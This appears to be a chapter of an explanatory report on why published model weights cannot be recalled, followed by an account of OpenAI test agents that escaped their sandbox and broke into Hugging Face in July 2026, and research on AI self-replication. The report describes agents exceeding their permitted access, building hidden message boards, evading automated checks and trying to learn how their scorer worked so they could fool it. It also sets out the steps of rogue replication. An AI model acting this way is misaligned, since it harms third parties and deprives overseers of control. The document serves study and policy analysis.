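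Such records could solve a puzzle in the published figures. The Pentagon said it had moved two-thirds of its workflows by day 108, and it took another 112 days to announce the end. That would make sense if staff moved the easiest workflows first. But if Michael is right, Maven, which seems to have been among the most deeply integrated, moved months before the last of the others. Either the department gave priority to its most important system, or integration was not the main cause of the delay, and certification, money or reluctant staff held up the others.

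Records of a phase-out would still mix the time people needed with the time they were given. To separate the two, an organisation could run a drill, switching off one model without warning for a day in a few randomly chosen offices and measuring how long each took to resume its work and how much worse that work became. Peacetime drills would understate the disruption a stop would cause during a war, but they would show which offices have no working fallback before anyone finds a fault in the model.

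## Why released model weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on its own service and those of three cloud companies. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option permanently. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Most developers of these models keep the training data and code private, although people often call the models "open source".

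### Why one copy is enough

A weights file is a long list of numbers. It works only when loaded into a program that follows the model's design, which developers of open models also publish. The program combines the numbers with a user's request to produce an answer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of these numbers and needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory in its original form (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). A model with 7 billion numbers, stored the same way, takes up 14 gigabytes, which someone with a 100-megabit home connection can download in about 20 minutes. Training a model may cost millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.

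A recall would remove a model for good only if it reached every copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer finds a serious fault and asks them all to delete it. Even if each of them has a 99.9% chance of complying, which is generous, ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If one of the ten holders then posts the file again and 100 people a day download it, there will be 10,000 new copies after 100 days.

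| Invented case | Copies ever made | Copies deleted | Copies left | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's own servers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Released model, when the recall ends | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Released model, 100 days after one holder reposts it | 20,000 | 9,990 | 10,010 | 50% |

The dental firm's coverage was poor but stayed at 70%. With released weights, coverage starts almost complete and keeps falling because the remaining copies can multiply.

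*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose publishers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing models. Other users had repackaged these models 8,164 times, or about 2.4 times each, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Deleting an original does not remove these versions, which are stored in other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites.

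Copies are spread unevenly, however. One publisher's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the repackaged versions, so many other models must have few or none. An obscure model that nobody repackages may well disappear. Three accounts produced 52% of the versions, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. A platform can make copies much harder to find by acting against a few accounts, but it cannot delete what people have already downloaded.

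### What a developer loses on release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts GPT-4o, whose flattering version OpenAI could replace for everyone in April 2025, with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. OpenAI could not replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, whatever fault turned up. Hugging Face has recorded over 3 million downloads of the model a month, though that figure probably includes many repeat downloads.

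A developer can monitor how people use a model it runs itself, but not how they use downloaded copies. To find faults in those copies, it depends on users to report them or on outsiders to look for them. It can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many applications are built on a few open models, an unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

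Users also change the models they download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and standard tests often miss the damage. After thousands of users have adapted a model, its developer no longer knows exactly what a patch would be applied to.

Releasing weights also removes the developer's control over who uses the model. A developer can block an abusive account on its own service, but it can only prohibit misuse of a downloaded copy through the licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 was an extra classifier that blocks certain requests. It would have failed on an open model because anyone running a copy could leave the classifier out.

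Finally, the developer loses the ability to shut the model down. Hosting sites can delete a model, but people who already have it can pass it on. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company can stop the sharing. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

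People who run their own copies gain most of the control that the developer loses. A hospital with an open model can monitor it, retrain it or switch it off without asking anyone. This helps if the hospital is careful, but if it is careless, a developer who finds a fault cannot fix the hospital's copy.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub.

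Meta responded with copyright claims. On 21 March, it sent GitHub a notice naming one repository and claiming that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent (Meta, 2023). Vice reported that one user's repository had gone offline and that Hugging Face's chief executive had warned people not to upload the weights. But CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several torrents, and Meta had no company to notify about those.

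LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all the tests Meta ran, but it was not a dangerous model by later standards, and Meta itself published the weights of later Llama models. The leak is more useful as evidence about restricted access, since LLaMA was limited to approved researchers for only about a week.

A faster response might not have helped. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o's flattery worked, even though it came much more slowly than Microsoft's deletion.

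### The attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the index, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media (2024). Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory's David Thiel had asked platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion.

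LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline at once. Eight months later it released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links deleted, but cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. Runway ML, which hosted the original copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, left the model on Hugging Face until late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still there, but described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

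Other users still offered the model on Hugging Face in mid-2026. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a page meant for testing older software, lists a file described as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean the files are identical.

More than a year passed before anyone found the problem in the training data, Runway took another eight months to remove the model, and it removed only one of many copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model from the main sites as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though not for determined ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, even casual users could find another copy on the same site.

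The problem was closer to misuse than to misalignment, because the people who made abusive images wanted them. But a developer trying to recall a misaligned model would face the same obstacles. The case also counts in favour of openness, since the Stanford researchers could inspect the training data only because LAION had published it.

### Removing safeguards and adding abilities

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, published a test of the safeguards in open models. A journalist removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with free software and an ordinary laptop, according to the law firm Akerman. Altered versions of Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 complied with dangerous requests that the originals refused. Google called this a known technical challenge for all open models, and Meta pointed to its policy of not releasing models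 that pose catastrophic risks without safeguards.

The test showed that the altered models would comply, but not that their answers would have worked. Even so, the result means that testing only the published version of a model gives weak evidence about the versions people will run. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing how dangerous it could become by retraining it for harmful tasks before release.

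Users can also make a released model more capable. Casper and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and others, who in 2025 greatly improved a model's results by training it on about 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and letting it reason for longer. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in summer 2024, before this method was available, so tests at release could not have measured the method's effect. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power could apply the method later.

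If better techniques reveal new abilities in a hosted model, its developer can test it again and restrict it. The developer of an open model has to allow for future techniques before release, which is why Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones. How much stricter they should be is a guess, because nobody can test a model with techniques that do not exist yet.

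### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive in a downloaded copy. One approach trains a finished model to refuse or forget dangerous material in a way that later training cannot easily undo. Developers often report that these defences withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

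Filtering the training data works better, because a model that never read about a subject has no knowledge of it to recover. Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues used filtering to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats, with less than 1% of the computing power needed to train it. The model resisted thousands of steps of retraining, but an attacker who can find the data may be able to do that much retraining in minutes for tens of dollars. A model that lacks the knowledge can also answer dangerous questions when a user gives it a textbook or a scientific paper. Wallace and colleagues tested a filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

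Filtering training data is much less promising against misalignment. It seems to work for removing whole fields of knowledge, such as parts of biology, but not for changing a model's tendencies, such as how toxic it is or whether it refuses harmful requests. Misalignment is largely a matter of tendencies, and developers cannot remove a tendency to flatter or deceive by leaving one subject out of the data.

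### How far open models lag behind

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, and that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

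If a lag of under a year also held for hacking, which these benchmarks don't establish, then by September 2027 anyone could download a model that hacks as well as OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI would still control every copy of Astra, but that would no longer prevent others from having the same hacking ability.

Not everyone who downloads a large model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-funded groups. Cost is a weaker barrier than this price suggests, because people can rent the chips and developers train small models to imitate large ones. About 41% of the altered models and related files in the 10a Labs survey were based on models small enough for a laptop or home computer.

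Hardware needs could still make a partial recall possible, because people are more likely to run large, heavily used models in commercial data centres, where NTIA expects takedown requests to work better. If cloud companies agreed to stop running a faulty model, they could shut down a large share of the running copies, though the stored copies would remain.

### Whether anyone has a plan

Most research on keeping control of AI systems assumes an operator who wants to keep control and takes basic precautions. With open models, some operators won't take any. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an early AI agent and told it to destroy humanity. The agent did no serious damage, but a much more capable one with the same instructions might.

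A common reply is that loss of control is mainly a problem for the laboratories. Because their models are ahead, they should run into dangerous behaviour first and warn everyone, and governments could then stop developers from publishing equally capable open models. People who think there is no plan doubt each part of this. A laboratory might keep quiet to protect its business, and researchers do not agree on what would count as a serious warning. Some developers believe so strongly in openness that they might publish anyway, and governments have not committed to stopping them.

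A ban would also have to cover every country with a capable developer, and governments would have to agree on it within the lag of less than a year. Even with a ban, thieves or insiders might leak the weights of closed models. Governments have tried for decades to suppress pirated films without much success, and suppressing a weights file could require severe penalties and intrusive surveillance.

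OpenAI has been more open than this argument assumes. It published accounts of its incidents in 2026, including the one in which a model in training got past its network restrictions. Getting governments to agree in under a year is a harder problem. Export controls like those on Fable 5 would not help, because they worked through a company that could cut off access.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. One of the two organisations that wrote the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models and so has an interest in the question. Tse and colleagues describe the evidence fairly, but there would be little evidence either way while open models are too weak to cause a loss of control. A better reason for optimism is that laboratories could use capable systems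 they control to defend against ones that nobody controls, though this works only if the laboratories stay ahead.

### Opening models in stages

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose basing how open a model should be on evidence of its safety. Under their proposal, most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The most capable models might never become open.

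This would give people time to notice faults while the developer can still correct every copy. The approved-download stage is the weakest part of the proposal, because LLaMA's approved researchers were also supposed to keep the weights private. Sandboxes are safer because users never receive a file they could leak. Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise in which users download part of a model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

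The proposal also depends on competitors following the same rules. Özcan and colleagues admit that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want government AI safety institutes to agree on common tests and thresholds. The European Union's code of practice encourages safeguards before release because open models are difficult to monitor afterwards, but the code is voluntary.

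### The case for open weights

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It judged open weights by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what closed models, search engines and already published models make possible. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to act.

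President Trump rescinded the executive order that led to NTIA's report in January 2025. By that July, according to Özcan and colleagues, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and a White House adviser had signalled support for American leadership in them. In 2024, NTIA judged that no existing model gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but Casper and colleagues note that developers of closed models have since reported approaching critical risk thresholds.

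The main weakness of waiting for evidence, as NTIA noted, is that researchers mostly study models that are already available. Proof that open weights are too dangerous might therefore arrive only after someone has published them. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly before release, but it would not justify restricting every model, since most will never turn out to be dangerous.

Publishing weights makes full coverage impossible, but it can shorten detection time for some faults. Some research on how models work inside requires direct access to the weights, which companies rarely give outsiders. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety research that became possible after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Outsiders can also use the weights to test a developer's claims.

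Open weights also make users less dependent on a single supplier. Users attached to GPT-4o could have kept their chatbot if OpenAI had published its weights, and the Pentagon could have kept an open model running after a dispute with its developer. Hospitals can use open models without sending patient data to another company, and security teams can adapt them to defend their own networks. But if OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could not have withdrawn the model from the people it was harming.

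### When irrecoverability matters

Nobody can recall the leaked LLaMA weights, and by now hardly anyone has reason to try. Most old models lose their appeal as better ones appear, and a weak model that nobody controls causes little harm if people cannot do much damage with it. But some outdated models can still be harmful. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was several generations out of date in 2026, yet people who want abusive images do not need the latest model, and each additional user can do more harm.

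Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, which limits the harm from a misaligned open model unless it becomes able to copy itself to new machines. Even a weak misaligned model becomes impossible to correct everywhere soon after release. The resulting harm depends mostly on the model's abilities, including any added by later training. Some faulty copies may be tolerable if the worst they do is flatter their users, but not if they could help someone make a pathogen.

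Being unable to recall weights matters most when a developer is the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability. Once equally capable weights are public, withholding another model achieves little, and releasing it would rightly count as less important under NTIA's test of marginal risk. The first developer has a harder choice because publishing cannot be reversed. Waiting six months for better tests deprives the public of six months of benefits but leaves the developer free to publish later, whereas a developer that publishes and then learns of a serious fault can only warn people and ask them to delete their copies.

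## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own computers as part of a test, and no customer depended on them, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any moment. But OpenAI didn't discover that the attackers were its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

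### Three days in July

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. An AI agent is given a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, the "flag". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, and some ran for several days.

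OpenAI later gave access to three investigators from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another and were using an unauthorised message board. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

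The attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so the worst of the attack may have ended by luck before anyone intervened.

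Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, about two days after it began, when its AI-assisted monitoring of security alerts flagged it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose model they used. It had tried to analyse the attackers' actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

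On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity inside its research network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the company's involvement the next day.

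### The warnings OpenAI had

The agents had been misbehaving for two months before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI staff then came across the problem several times.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No wider response |
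| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of a shared internal service, after their activity had crashed it | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs |

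Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the service, which incidentally erased the messages. The model still tended to cheat and cooperate, and within about a day of the restart, agents had regained internet access and built a new board.

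The trade publication IANS also saw the problem as one of organisation in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI largely agrees, admitting in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

Only OpenAI has given an account of what its staff knew in May and June, and outsiders have not checked it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

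### Detection, decision and containment

The attack began on 11 July and was detected nine days later. OpenAI took less than a day to decide to act, since it was already stopping the tests while it investigated. Containment took three to nine days, depending on which step counts as the last. The agents did much of the damage in only 13 hours, so even an instant shutdown on 20 July would have come a week too late to prevent it.

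The diagnosis changes if we count from 26 June, when agents first took administrator control of the internal service. On-call staff saw related activity the next day, but OpenAI did not stop the agents for another 23 days, which looks like an intervention failure. It could also count as a detection failure, because the staff did not grasp how serious the behaviour was. Either way, an earlier alert would not have been enough without someone who understood it and had the authority to keep the tests switched off.

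Stopping the agents took more than ending their runs. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. They blocked ExploitGym, cut network access and began rebuilding the affected systems. Shutting down the first model would not have been enough, because agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access on 19 July with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

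By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still running, which shows that a developer can lose track of a copy even when it holds all of them.

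OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, partly because of the approaching Astra model. The 11-day stop in September followed a separate incident. These pauses gave staff time to repair the research environment before putting more capable models into it. They did not help to contain the July agents, which OpenAI had already shut down.

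OpenAI has also tried to shorten the first two stages. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because on 27 June staff had an alert and let the agents continue.

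### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the main message board. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

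The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

To study motives, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI readers classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

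The agents' written reasoning contains little of the hostility or desire to survive that people often imagine in a loss of control. Many agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Most continued, often because their task seemed impossible and other agents were already attacking. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents rarely tried to deceive people, and those attempts were weak, but they often tried to get around automated checks. Some agreed to experiments that might end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents.

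OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. In training, agents had sometimes been rewarded for finding answers in ways their developers had not intended, and they did this more often as one of the training runs progressed. This resembles the more ordinary case of rewarding answers that persuade graders, except that these agents could act on the habit outside the test.

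### Two slower discoveries

In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. The delay in telling the government, which could have been anything from a day to two months, matters because the government is best placed to judge how sensitive the files were and to look for other damage. By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials.

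Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, though it may have known earlier. The tests were misconfigured, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic could stop its own models, but removing a package from other people's computers requires the owners' cooperation. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's admission may have led Anthropic to check its own records.

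Long delays are likely when companies assume that a test is sealed, because they have little reason to look for its effects outside. Hugging Face had good monitoring and announced the intrusion within days, but a smaller organisation might never have noticed.

### Capable agents or a badly built test

One explanation is that OpenAI built the test badly. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* argues that switching off the safety filters and relying on weak network isolation were "architecture and configuration decisions", and that a mediocre model with broad access can be more dangerous than a better one that is tightly contained. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the lessons of the incident are mostly old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and granting least privilege, and that only the attacker's speed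 and autonomy were new.

The test's design also helped create the motive. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents, so they did not need to copy themselves to new machines, an ability that researchers test for separately.

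Their large number also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that together the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

OpenAI's experiments are the best evidence for this explanation. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents would have achieved much less than 700, but one agent found the working credentials, and it might have been among the seven. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its test setups.

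Those who emphasize intelligence can reply that weaker models in the same setting would have done less. An early chatbot with the same access would probably have failed its tasks without escaping the sandbox. These agents found several previously unknown software flaws, and they regained internet access after OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. If so, the isolation may have looked adequate until agents were capable enough to defeat it, and its weakness depended partly on their ability.

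GPT-5.6 Sol offers a partial comparison, since it faced the same test and accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. But it is about the same size as the research model, so the difference may come more from that model's training for persistence and teamwork than from general ability. The published figures also omit how many agents OpenAI started on each model. If it started far fewer on GPT-5.6 Sol, the 5% share would not show that the model was less inclined to join in or less able to help.

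OpenAI's experiment kept the test and changed the safeguards around the model. The missing experiment would keep the July set-up and run progressively weaker models in it, inside a properly sealed copy of the network. If the attacks stopped below some level of ability, developers would have evidence for a capability threshold. If weaker models only took longer to carry out the attacks, the set-up would still be dangerous, but staff would have more time to respond.

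The agents' ability explains the speed of the harm better than it explains OpenAI's delay in noticing it. The agents rarely tried to deceive people, staff had seen warning signs since May, and the most useful monitors were not running on the tests. A less capable swarm might have needed weeks to do what this one did in 13 hours, and noticing it after nine days could then have been soon enough. One of the three investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If agents keep getting faster, a company that learns of an attack only from the victim's announcement will be too late, even if it can switch off every agent.

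## Whether an AI must be highly capable to exploit its deployment

OpenAI's test in July 2026 gave its agents access, time and numbers, but the agents also needed considerable skill to turn these into a break-in. People who think ability decides the danger can argue more generally that access, copies and dependence do nothing unless a system uses them, and that using them against people determined to stop it takes planning, deception, money and technical skill. A weak system lacks these, so people can remove it once they care enough to try. On this view, deployment decides how difficult it is to correct a system, but ability decides whether correction is possible.

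Bengio and colleagues give the reply some support in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They judged existing systems too weak to cause a loss of control, because doing so would require using several abilities in sequence, over long periods, in the real world. When models showed such abilities in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

The reply depends heavily on the word "determined". For months, OpenAI was not determined to remove GPT-4o, and some Pentagon staff were not determined to remove Claude. Self-copying software is a good test of the reply because it covers both extremes of capability. Computer worms have spread for decades with no intelligence, and researchers have measured how much skill an AI system would need to keep itself running against its developer's wishes.

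### What a system needs to survive without its developer

METR called this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a distinct class of threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities. A system has to obtain its own weights, which its developer normally guards. It needs to get money or computing power to run new copies. It has to install itself on other machines and get the copies working. It also has to keep its access to those machines and avoid human control for a long time.

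The models of early 2025 were uneven across these abilities. They did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a computer on a cloud company's website. They could sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the kind of identity check banks use. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on weights and to set up copies that would keep running. The Institute concluded that models would struggle to use ordinary financial services "without human enablers".

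The best model had more than a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If that model had to get four such steps right in a row, with one try at each, it would succeed about once in 42,000 times. If it could retry each step until it worked, it would need about 57 attempts in total, on average.

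How capable a system must be to exploit its deployment therefore depends on how closely people watch it. It must be very capable if one failed attempt raises an alarm. If nobody reads the logs, a mediocre system can keep trying, although retrying won't help with a task it can never do.

Deployment can also supply some of the four abilities. A system whose developer has published its weights does not have to steal them, and an agent connected to a customer's cloud account already has computing power. But a model with both still has to set up working copies and keep them running, which were among the hardest tasks for models.

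### Laboratory results since 2023

The UK AI Security Institute has followed 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. However, the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and a system in the real world would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing. The Institute therefore thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled setting.

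The Institute had also seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. In earlier work, it had suggested that models might lack the ability to escape more than the motive, and cited experiments in which they had tried. But researchers had given those models strong reasons to try. Air and colleagues describe one experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%.

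Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the newest evidence on ability in May 2026. They instructed AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The table gives two success rates because some models refused in some runs.

| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
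| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4 broke into the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, and its advantage came mostly from the long work of installing the copy. The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model because they could not reach their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI hold. These results show that the models could spread an AI system, but not that they could escape their developers.

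In one experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it broke into machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn and copied itself to each, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then stopped the chain.

The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details that the agent could find after breaking in. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. On the internet, an agent would have to find poorly protected machines with the specialised chips that a model needs, and few machines have those chips. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

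The scarcity of easy targets is an important protection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour and always has another easy target. With a 33% success rate, one copy would become about 1,000 in a day. At 6%, the rate a larger Qwen model achieved at the third link of another chain, that would take five days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so even the less successful system would have spread widely before a typical company noticed. The scarcity gives less protection against more capable systems, which could break into better-defended machines.

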